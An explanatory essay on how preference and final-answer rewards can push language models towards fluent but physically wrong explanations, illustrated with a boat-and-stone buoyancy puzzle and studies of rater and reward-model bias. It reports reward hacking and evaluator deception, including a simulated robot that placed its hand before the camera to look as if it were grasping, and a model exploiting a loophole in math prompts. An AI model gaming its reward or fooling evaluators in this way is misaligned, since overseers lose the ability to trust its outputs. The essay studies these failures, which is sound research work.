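# How reward training can favour fluent explanations over correct physical reasoning

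## What the reward sees and what the physics requires

Training a large language model broadly has two phases. The model first learns to predict text, and then, in post-training, developers adjust it with rewards, which are numbers that rate its responses. Ideally, the reward would track whether a response is correct. In practice, it comes from something easier to obtain, such as a person's preference between two responses, a match with an answer key, or marks from another AI model. In physics, these ratings can fail to match correctness, because an explanation can be fluent (well worded, well organised and assured in tone) and still describe something that no object would do. There is considerable theory about how reward training might push models towards such explanations, but few controlled experiments on physics.

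A small puzzle shows the problem. A boat floats on a closed pond with a stone in it. The stone has a mass of 5 kg and a density of 2.5 kg per litre. Someone throws it overboard and it sinks. Does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? Here is a short answer:

> It falls. In the boat the stone displaces 5 litres of water; on the bottom it displaces only 2.

And here is a longer one:

> The water level stays the same. By Archimedes' principle, the stone displaces water either way, through the hull while it is in the boat and directly once it is on the bottom. Since no water enters or leaves the pond, the total displacement is conserved.

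The short answer is right. A floating load displaces its own weight of water, and a litre of water has a mass of 1 kg, so the boat displaces an extra 5 litres while it carries the stone. A sunken stone displaces only its own volume, which is 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 litres. The difference of 3 litres lowers a pond of 30 square metres by a tenth of a millimetre, which is too little to notice from the bank. The longer answer correctly says that the stone displaces water either way, but it wrongly treats the two amounts as equal. No law conserves displacement, and once the stone is on the bottom, the pond floor supports 3 of its 5 kilograms.

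A demonstration by the University of Maryland (2014) runs the same puzzle in an aquarium, with a lead weight for the stone and a strip of black tape to mark the water level, and the level does fall. According to the accompanying text, many middle school students can cite both laws of buoyancy though nobody has taught them exactly what "displacement" means. In a companion puzzle, the University of Maryland's *Answer #348* (2024), the "rock" is a piece of oak, which floats beside the boat and leaves the water level unchanged. The longer answer's conclusion is therefore right for wood and wrong for stone. A grader has to think about density to tell the two cases apart, because the answer's wording doesn't distinguish them.

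### How the training works

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a vast body of text, mostly from the web, and nobody rates its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, gives an example from the base model Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied the right name and then rambled about executive orders and calendar trivia. The web contains both good and bad explanations of buoyancy, so a pretrained model presumably gives some probability to each of the pond answers. Fine-tuning on sample dialogues then teaches the model to answer questions, and reward training usually starts from there. Researchers call the model under training the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

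In preference training, often called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), people read two responses to the same prompt and choose one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the policy is then trained to score well with it. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach others followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Lambert points out that the chosen response need not be correct. People only have to prefer it to the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong.

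The usual reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The chance that a person picks the first response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the longer pond answer. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores that answer ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 above the short one. Correctness affects the score only to the extent that it influenced the raters' choices.

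The policy then trains on the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probability distributions differ. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The penalty helps prevent gibberish, but it measures distance from the starting model, which may already have sometimes gotten the physics wrong.

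It also limits the growth of a small bias less than one might hope. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the starting odds between any two responses by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in their scores. With the gap of 0.85 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor is about 4,800. A model that began at ten to one in favour of the correct pond answer would end at roughly 480 to one against it. A 70% preference among raters can therefore become near-certainty in the policy, though real training runs need not reach that optimum and nobody measured these numbers.

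A final-answer reward uses no raters. A program compares the last line of the response with a known answer and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. As Lambert puts it, the reward is given regardless of how the model got there. This is the usual form of RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), the method behind the "reasoning" models that appeared from late 2024. Training samples several answers to each question, shifts the policy towards the correct ones, and repeats. On the pond question, "it falls, because the sinking stone presses the water down" earns a 1 even though the explanation is wrong. A guess would earn the same reward one time in three. Asking how far the level drops would make guessing much harder but still would not test the explanation.

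Many of these systems use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. If $G$ responses earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

that is, how far its reward lies above the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Let eight responses to the pond question include three that end in "falls". Each of those three gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the others about −0.77. Under a final-answer reward every token in a response receives the same advantage, so the sentence about the stone pressing the water down gets its +1.29 along with the rest. And if all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. That happens a lot in physics.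 *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026), which trained the model Qwen3-VL-8B on a set of physics problems called PhysReason, found no variation in the outcome reward in 29.9% of groups.

Rubric rewards also score the explanation. An AI judge marks a response on several features, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. In *Decoupled Physical Modeling and Execution for Physics Reasoning* (2026), for instance, a judge marks each criterion for the physical set-up and the calculation separately, and the training adds the weighted average of these marks to separate scores for the final answer and format. What a rubric reward favours depends on its criteria and their weights. Lambert reproduces a prompt for writing science rubrics that names clarity and style as possible criteria alongside factual correctness, though it reserves its "essential" category for critical facts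 and safety checks. If a rubric for the pond question gave 5 points for stating that the level falls, 3 for invoking Archimedes' principle and 2 for a well-organised explanation, the polished wrong answer would score 5 out of 10, the same as a bare "it falls".

### True reward, proxy reward and two ways to miss

The true reward of a response is the score it would get from a judge who always knew whether it was correct. The proxy reward is the score that training uses. All of the rewards above are proxies, and training improves the proxy whether or not the true reward improves. According to Lambert, over-optimisation typically improves the true objective for a while as the proxy rises, and then makes it worse. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts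 too, but the score measures the wrong thing. Lambert's examples include verbose, confident-sounding responses that are no more helpful.

People tend to lump two different faults together here. One is a reward that scores fluent justifications higher. (A justification is the text a model gives in support of its answer, whether or not that text produced the answer.) The other is a reward that ignores the justification altogether. They come apart on three responses to the pond question:

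| Response | Correct? | Reward that favours fluent text | Final-answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short: "It falls: 5 litres in the boat, 2 on the bottom" | Yes | Low | 1 |
| Polished: "It stays the same, by Archimedes' principle" | No | High | 0 |
| Polished: "It falls, because the sinking stone presses the water down" | Conclusion only | High | 1 |

A reward that favours fluency can pull a model towards a wrong conclusion, and harder optimisation makes this worse. A final-answer reward never pulls a model towards a wrong conclusion, as long as the answer key and the matching program are sound. It fails on the third response, where it reinforces bad physics that happened to precede a right answer. It also does not particularly reward polish. If a model trained this way writes fluent nonsense, the fluency probably came from pretraining or an earlier round of preference training, and the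 final-answer reward merely failed to remove the nonsense.

Raters who know more physics, or who pay less attention to style, would help with the first fault but not the second, which involves no rater. To fix the second, the developer has to start scoring the steps, but doing so carelessly, for example with a judge who likes tidy derivations, replaces the second fault with the first.

### Three kinds of physical task

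The damage a proxy can do depends on how well anyone can check the answer. This varies a great deal across problems in physical reasoning, which involve working out what objects, materials and forces will do.

Textbook problems are the easiest to check because they state the relevant facts and usually end in a number or formula that a program can compare with a key. However, *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which uses a rubric to train models on physics images, finds such matching brittle when answers differ in notation, unit prefixes or precision. Programs can also check some of the working. The checker in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* runs an average of 7.34 tests on each response. It fully rejects only 4.9% of the correct responses that execute successfully, but its false positives reach 15.8%, most often because the tests don't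 cover a wrong final simplification. The checker is accurate enough to be useful in training, but a policy could learn to exploit the errors it misses.

Everyday questions rarely come with an answer key. Suppose the owner of the boat asks whether to throw the stone out to fit under a low bridge. A lighter boat floats higher, which brings its roof closer to the bridge, so the owner should keep the stone or add another. The question doesn't mention buoyancy or the boat's height above the water. The effect of weight on that height is a hidden constraint, an unstated physical fact that rules out an otherwise attractive option. Researchers can write such questions with known answers and score a model on them. In ordinary use, no program has the answer to check a response against, and the person asking often doesn't know it either.

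Practical and robot tasks, such as machining a part or having a robot arm lift the stone out of the boat, have a different sort of check, which is what physically happens. The tape on the aquarium works this way, since one moves the weight and looks at the tape. A sensor can automate the observation, but only after the action, which takes time and sometimes breaks a tool or capsizes a boat. A simulator takes less time and avoids the damage, but it can test only the physics that somebody built into it. Judging the written plan beforehand takes even less effort, but it brings back the problem of text that sounds right.

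### Three gaps between training and use

Clearly showing that some reward favours fluent errors would not establish how a model answers the pond question, because the habit would also have to carry over from the tasks that earned the reward. It may have to cross three gaps, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Raters see a limited range of topics. They may have rewarded assured, well-structured prose about history or cooking without reading any about buoyancy. Lambert reports that preference training generalises across domains far better than fine-tuning on example responses, which is usually considered a strength. This gives some reason to expect the same style in explanations of buoyancy, but whether it also leads to wrong physics needs a separate test.

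The move from checkable problems to uncheckable ones matters most for final-answer rewards. A model may learn to reach textbook answers by solution hacking, which means guessing, searching for or recalling the answer instead of deriving it as the problem asks. This works when there is an answer key, but without one the user has to rely on the justification, which the reward never scored. Practice on checkable problems may also teach real physics, however. Lambert notes that the gains carry over to new questions and to "(some)" domains.

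The last gap is between textbook problems and practice. In the Maryland puzzle, we are told that the pond is closed and that the rock quickly sinks, which is most of what one needs to know. In practice, the pond may have an outflow, and the supposed rock may be a piece of oak. A model can have the law of buoyancy right and still give the wrong answer because it didn't check what the object in the boat was made of. A reward based on problems that always state the material doesn't train the model to check.

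## How human ratings and reward models come to favour fluent explanations

Suppose a rater in preference training has to pick the better of the two pond answers. The rater can't check them by throwing a stone out of a boat, and the change in water level would be too small to see anyway. Working the problem out might take a few minutes for someone who remembers the laws of buoyancy and much longer for someone who doesn't. The rater could instead judge by how the answers read. The longer one names a principle, gives a reason and sounds confident, and in most writing those are decent signs that the writer knows the subject.

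Raters have little time to work through the responses they judge. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score a pair of responses for overall quality and £0.60 to check a pair for specific errors. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical pair took less than a minute and a half to score and less than three minutes to check.

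### What raters miss

Hosking and colleagues also measured what such raters overlook. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, including one to sound cautious and uncertain and another to sound authoritative. Crowdworkers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a smaller sample. The crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the authoritative responses, and the researchers in 24.6%. For the cautious responses, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. If the smaller sample is typical, the crowdworkers caught at most about one in eleven of the faulty authoritative responses and at most a little over half of the faulty cautious ones.

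The models in this experiment are long out of date, and the researchers checked only about 60 responses per style. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But this doesn't explain why the crowdworkers reported three times as many errors in the cautious responses when the researchers found half as many, so tone seems to have influenced the crowdworkers' judgments. When other crowdworkers gave each response a single overall score, which is closer to what a reward model learns from, a factual error lowered the score much less than a refusal to answer did.

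None of that text was about physics. Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, asked about 100 physics students at Göttingen to rate explanations for three mechanics questions. Each question came with four explanations, all labelled as ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had written three, all of them wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written the fourth, which was correct. The students clearly rated the correct explanation highest on a question about waves and on one about rolling cylinders, which most of them had seen as an exercise a few weeks earlier.

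The last, harder question concerned scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water, which gather in the middle after someone stirs the water and takes out the spoon. Friction slows the water near the bottom, and this slower water flows inwards and carries the scraps along. One of ChatGPT's explanations invoked a buoyancy effect and said that the scraps settle in the middle because of a "natural balancing of the currents". Currents do matter here, but that phrase would fit almost any outcome. The students rated the explanation's language about as highly as that of the correct one. They rated its scientific accuracy only slightly lower, though that difference was statistically significant.

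Students' ratings of accuracy and language correlated at between 0.45 and 0.60 across the three questions. Dahlkemper and colleagues take this as a sign that good writing makes bad physics more credible. The influence could partly run the other way, since a correct explanation may be easier to follow. Students who reported knowing more about rolling and waves were better at telling right explanations from wrong ones. Self-reported knowledge made no difference on the stirred water question, which few students understood. They spent an average of 14 minutes on the whole survey, or a little over a minute per explanation, which is roughly the pace of paid rating work.

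*Unreflected Acceptance* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) estimates how often people accept wrong physics outright. The researchers gave 27 students with a background in physics half an hour and access to ChatGPT to solve four problems from the Physics Olympiad, a competition for high school students. The students could mark each reply as good, neutral or bad. They accepted 91% of the correct replies and 57% of the wrong ones. These rates seem to leave out the neutral votes, because otherwise they would imply far more approval than the 47% that the students gave. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly, so wrong replies were unusually common, and the students may not have expected that.

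Newer models make subtler mistakes. Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026), in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, asked 24 groups of introductory physics students to evaluate a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini. The problem was to plot the height of a small sphere as it rolls down inside a spinning bowl. The model set up most of the analysis but skipped the numerical integration and only described the curve qualitatively. Fifteen of the groups had prepared by solving a related problem, and many of these accepted the solution largely because it looked polished and organised. Several others objected to it because of their own misconceptions. The remaining nine groups had prepared by answering questions about the flaws in another AI solution, and several of them noticed the missing integration. The study gives no counts for these patterns. Two experts also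 gave the solution four or five out of five on every criterion, so the groups that gave it high marks were close to the experts' ratings, but they showed no evidence of having checked it.

One study seems to point the other way. In *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, Suárez and González (2026) had 20 trainee physics teachers write down how they would judge a solution, spend 75 minutes on a problem about the electric field of a charged rod, and then ask a chatbot to solve it. None of them accepted the chatbot's solution on a first reading, even though every solution was correct. So people who have just struggled with a problem can be quite cautious about a polished answer to it.

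The trainees' caution doesn't show that they could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and Suárez and González could not measure this because their sample contained no wrong solutions. Sixteen trainees leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something first. Ten of them had failed to solve the problem themselves, and one trainee explained that without understanding the integration, there was no way to know whether it was correct. A rater who has to choose between two responses usually can't ask for more time, so they pick the one they lean towards. The reward model then receives the same label as it would from a rater who was certain.

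### The break-even point

How good do raters have to be before the correct answer wins? Return to the pond, and suppose that a rater spots the physical error in the longer answer with probability $q$ and then always picks the short one. A rater who misses the error picks the fluent answer 80% of the time. The correct answer then wins with probability

$$P(\text{correct wins}) = q + 0.2\,(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.8\,q.$$

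A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices sets the difference between the two scores to the log of the odds:

| Chance of spotting the error ($q$) | Correct answer wins | Score of the correct answer minus the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −1.39 |
| 0.125 | 30% | −0.85 |
| 0.3 | 44% | −0.24 |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | +0.41 |

These numbers are illustrative and nobody has measured them for the pond question. At $q = 0.3$, nearly a third of raters see exactly what is wrong, and the reward model still scores the wrong answer higher by 0.24. The sign flips at $q = 0.375$. (The 70% preference for the longer answer assumed earlier corresponds to $q = 0.125$.)

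Replacing the 80% with another share $f$ above one half gives a break-even point of $1 - 1/(2f)$, which is 0.17 when $f$ is 60% and approaches 0.5 as $f$ approaches 100%. In this model, the correct answer therefore wins whenever more than half of the raters spot the error, however strongly the rest lean towards fluent text.

Hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help below the break-even point. At $q = 0.3$, if three people rate each pair independently and the majority decides, the correct answer wins 41% of the time, compared with 44% with one rater. The majority vote reduces noise in the ratings, and that noise had been raising the correct answer's win rate.

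The studies above give a rough idea of where $q$ might lie. The students in Krupp and colleagues' experiment rejected 43% of wrong replies, which would put them slightly above break-even. The crowdworkers who read authoritative text for Hosking and colleagues caught at most 9%, which is far below it. However, neither group was choosing between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. That choice may well be easier, because a rater who sees two answers disagree knows that one of them is wrong.

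The value of $q$ also depends on what the rater can see. In a 2017 experiment, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots from human choices between pairs of short video clips, fitting a reward model to the choices much as developers now do for text. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked as if it were grasping it. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from Human Preferences*, describes this as tricking the evaluators, though the behaviour doesn't require any intent to deceive. The clips contained little information about depth, so a hand in front of the object and a hand around it looked alike, and the raters rewarded both. An expert in robotics watching the same clips would have had the same trouble. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene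 that made depth easy to judge, which in effect raised $q$ without changing the raters.

A written explanation of the pond leaves out the water level in the same way. Raters have only the text to judge by unless they work out the physics themselves.

### What the reward model picks up

The reward model is trained on tens of thousands of comparisons on many topics, including the raters' verdict on the pond, and it learns whatever features predict their choices. A numbered list is easy to detect in an answer on any subject, but the distinction between displacing water by weight and by volume helps predict choices on very few questions.

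To find out which features raise a response's score, researchers have to change its style without changing its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a response to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were model rewrites. They made 100 pairs for each of five features, collected three human judgements on each pair, and compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

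The structured version of a response, usually one with a list, won 89.5% of the time, and the longer version won 60.1%. The reward models differed from the human majority's choice in only about 15% of pairs for structure, but in more than half for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. So the preference for lists seems to come from the raters, while the reward models largely developed the preference for jargon and vague generalities in training.

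Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. A small preference in the data can apparently become a much larger one in the reward model, perhaps because jargon often accompanies other things people like, such as detail. The three AI judges in the study had similar biases, which matters because developers also use such judges to mark physics answers.

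Reward models can be biased towards short answers as well as long ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where padding a correct solution need not make it wrong. The oldest model favoured padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, had the opposite bias, and more often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

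Fein and colleagues' results on hedging are more consistent. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and left others direct. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the direct one, although the hedged one is less misleading. The models also tended to favour answers that agreed with the user. On questions that a model got right without a suggestion from the user, a wrong suggestion led it to score the wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. A boat owner who asks "the level stays the same, right?" could therefore raise the polished pond answer's score further.

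Both of these studies chose in advance which features to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a language model to propose them. Given two responses with different scores, the model suggests a behaviour that might explain the gap. A second model then adds this behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the other, and the suggestion passes if both edits change the scores as predicted. Fewer than half of the suggestions passed, even after training, so any single suggestion warrants some caution. One recurring pattern was that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B gave higher scores to explanations that break a process into ordered steps.

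He and colleagues count this as a preference for real quality. They are more suspicious of six other patterns, including padding, polished wording and assertive phrasing. Another of the six is adding precise-looking uncertainty, such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence". This is compatible with the penalty for hedging, because a plain admission of doubt seems to lower the score, while a numerical range can look like expertise whether or not anyone calculated it.

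### Which of these matter for physics

None of these three studies separately tested physical explanations. Bharadwaj and colleagues took most of their questions from general chat and used questions about language-processing research to test vagueness. He and colleagues trained their explainer mainly on a general preference data set. Fein and colleagues came closest. They used mathematics, commonsense questions and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions that includes some physics, but their averages combine the physics with everything else.

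Some of the biases would still matter a good deal if they carry over. Vagueness is probably the most worrying, because a vague explanation of a physical event is hard to prove wrong. "The level depends on the balance between weight and displacement" is true of the pond but makes no definite prediction, much like the explanation about balancing currents in the glass. Jargon causes a similar problem. Much of the wrong pond answer's authority comes from the phrase "the total displacement is conserved", which uses the vocabulary of real conservation laws.

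The penalty for hedging could do a different sort of damage. Good answers to practical questions often include a condition, such as "it falls, provided the thing you throw out sinks". If reward models treat conditions like expressions of doubt, they would penalise the words that keep the boat owner from assuming that oak behaves like stone. This is conjecture for now, because the experiments on hedging tested only expressions of doubt. Length seems the least important, since its effect doesn't have a consistent sign.

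The step-by-step format is harder to judge, because it helps readers who intend to check the steps but makes the longer pond answer look already checked to readers who don't.

### When style and correctness go together

One could object that favouring fluent explanations is mostly harmless. A full derivation takes more room than a guess, and people who understand a mechanism can usually explain it in order, so a rater or reward model that favours length and structure will be right more often than not. Some evidence supports this. When Hosking and colleagues checked facts themselves, they found errors in 18.6% of responses in complex, technical language and 25.0% of those in simple language. The Göttingen students' favourite explanations of rolling and waves were well written and correct.

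The objection is a good account of how the bias arises, but the safety of relying on it depends on the cases where style and correctness part ways. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, separates these cases. It pairs correct and incorrect responses and varies which of the two has the more elaborate style. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report how often several reward models pick the correct one:

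| Reward model | Correct response has more style | Equal style | Wrong response has more style |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88% | 76% | 50% |
| INF, a much larger model | 93% | 80% | 52% |
| FsfairX with a correction for length | 60% | 74% | 80% |

The middle column shows that these models recognise correctness to some extent, but when style favours the wrong response, they do no better than chance. The much larger model has nearly the same problem. The correction in the last row estimates how much length adds to the score and subtracts it. This reverses the original model's strengths and weaknesses, leaving overall accuracy unchanged at 71%.

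Shinoda and colleagues also give a science example, in which two responses explain why leaves change colour in autumn. One correctly says, in two sentences, that the green chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. The other uses bold text and several paragraphs to credit a nonexistent "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the second response higher, at −3.0312 against −3.0468. The gap is equivalent to only a 50.4% preference, so it's more that the formatting made up for the error than that the model scored the hormone claim as correct.

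A reward model can learn to favour fluency even when raters make no mistakes, if fluent responses are more often correct. If raters always chose the correct answer, and the more fluent response were correct in 70% of pairs, a reward model that could detect fluency but no physics would learn to score fluent responses 0.85 higher. This is the same gap as when 70% of raters are misled into choosing the polished pond answer. Real reward models detect some physics, so the effect should be smaller, but better raters alone would not remove it. The correlation between fluency and correctness may also weaken once a policy trains against the score and learns to produce fluent answers without making them correct. In some experiments, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after such training.

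### Repairing the preference data

If the bias comes from a correlation in the data, one remedy is to add examples that weaken it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither response showed a given feature, such as jargon, used GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing response, and trained the reward model to keep scoring that response lower. Jargon then appears in many losing responses, so it is no longer a useful clue to which response is better.

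This worked well where the reward models had been furthest from human judgement. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only by 3.4 for length. It rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for flattery of the user, from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had not favoured these two features more than people did, so the new data overcorrected them. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The researchers altered the data and the biases changed in response, which is better evidence for the role of training data than the correlations are.

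He and colleagues used a similar method on the suspicious patterns that their explainer had found, and compared the results with training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. On a benchmark of responses designed to exploit reward models, the targeted data raised RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.7%. Ordinary data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the improvement came from more training. The targeted data made more of a difference in the benchmark's category for broken reasoning, the closest to bad physics, where it raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.3%, compared with 79.3% for ordinary data.

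Developers can also modify a reward model after training it. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers. Subtracting it reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models they tested. The same method could not reduce harmful agreement with the user without also losing some useful agreement.

These repairs all reduce the credit for style, but none supplies missing physics. The method with rewritten pairs also assumes that the original labels are correct. Suppose raters saw two equally plain answers to the pond question, "it stays the same, since the stone displaces water either way" and "it falls, since the stone displaces less on the bottom", and chose the first. The method would then make the second answer, which is correct, more fluent and train the reward model to score it lower. He et al. prevent some of these errors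 by keeping a rewritten pair only if the chosen response is still better in substance, but for the pond question, that check requires a judge who knows that the water level falls.

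## What training against a flawed reward does to a model

A reward model that scores the wrong pond answer slightly too high does no harm until a policy trains against it. When 30% of raters spot the error, the wrong answer's reward is only 0.24 higher than the correct answer's, which corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons. Training can turn even this small lead into a policy that gives the wrong answer a large majority of the time.

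### How a small lead grows

For each prompt, the best policy under the objective of preference training, the reward minus β times the KL divergence, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

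The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The odds of one response over another therefore change by the factor $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ used earlier.

Suppose the starting model gives the correct pond answer 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. With a β of 0.1, the wrong answer's lead of 0.24 multiplies its odds by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. Its odds rise from 3:7 to nearly 5:1, so the model now gives the wrong answer about 83% of the time. The factor of 11 is roughly the raters' odds of 56:44 raised to the tenth power.

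The same arithmetic works in favour of the correct answer once the raters pass the break-even point. Here is how often a model that starts at 70% would be right after training:

| Chance that a rater spots the error | Score of the correct answer minus the wrong one | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | −0.85 | 50% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | −0.24 | 65% | 51% | 17% |
| 0.375 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
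| 0.5 | +0.41 | 78% | 90% | 99% |

Raters who catch the error half the time aren't much better than raters who catch it 30% of the time, but at the smallest β, training on their ratings produces a model that is almost always right instead of mostly wrong.

The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that all correct responses share one score and all wrong responses share another, and that the answer to this prompt can change without affecting the answers to other prompts. None of these assumptions is quite true. Training usually stops short of the optimum, and a network uses the same weights for every prompt.

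A model can write a polished correct answer as well as a plain correct one or a polished wrong one. The reward models that Shinoda and colleagues tested usually picked the correct response when both responses had the same style, so the polished correct answer would often score highest, and training would then favour it. A flawed reward should therefore do most of its damage where the model can't find the right answer or the reward model can't recognise it.

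Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n responses and keep the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so if every wrong pond answer scores even slightly higher than every correct one, the answer chosen from four is wrong unless all four are correct. For the model that starts at 70% accuracy, the chosen answer is wrong 76% of the time.

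### When proxy and true reward part

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how performance on the true objective changes as a policy is optimised against a proxy. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of these. They then optimised policies against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

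If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where the fitted constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and on the method. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. The KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

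Random errors in the proxy would not produce such a downturn. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score, though by less than it raised the proxy score. The fall requires some other kind of error, such as rewarding a feature that accompanies quality in ordinary responses but no longer does when the policy takes it to extremes.

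The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation in methods like DPO (direct preference optimisation), which train the policy directly on the comparisons. Correcting for length did not eliminate it.

More preference data helps, but slowly. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

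$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Taken at face value, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about a quarter. The formula also implies that the safe amount of optimisation grows with the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and it fitted well. They selected or reweighted sampled responses, however, and did not train a policy.

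Both experiments treat a reward model's scores as the truth. But a gold model might score the polished pond answer higher, and a proxy that copied it perfectly would then reward bad physics too. Aouad and colleagues' labels contain errors in some runs, but these are random and average out, whereas errors that most raters share, as in the pond example, would not.

Some rewards produce no true improvement. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal reasoning with a reward for surface features, including citations and legalese. Over about 15,000 reward calls, this proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. This is probably the closest analogue to rewarding physics answers for jargon and named principles. But the researchers designed the reward to favour appearance, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary preference training does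 the same.

Training against a flawed reward can make a model worse at the intended task. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. On problems without the loophole, the model's score peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. The training included a KL penalty, but its β of 0.001 was far too small to prevent the model from exploiting a loophole worth a whole extra point of reward. Restricting the updates to directions learned from clean examples kept the true score above 0.5.

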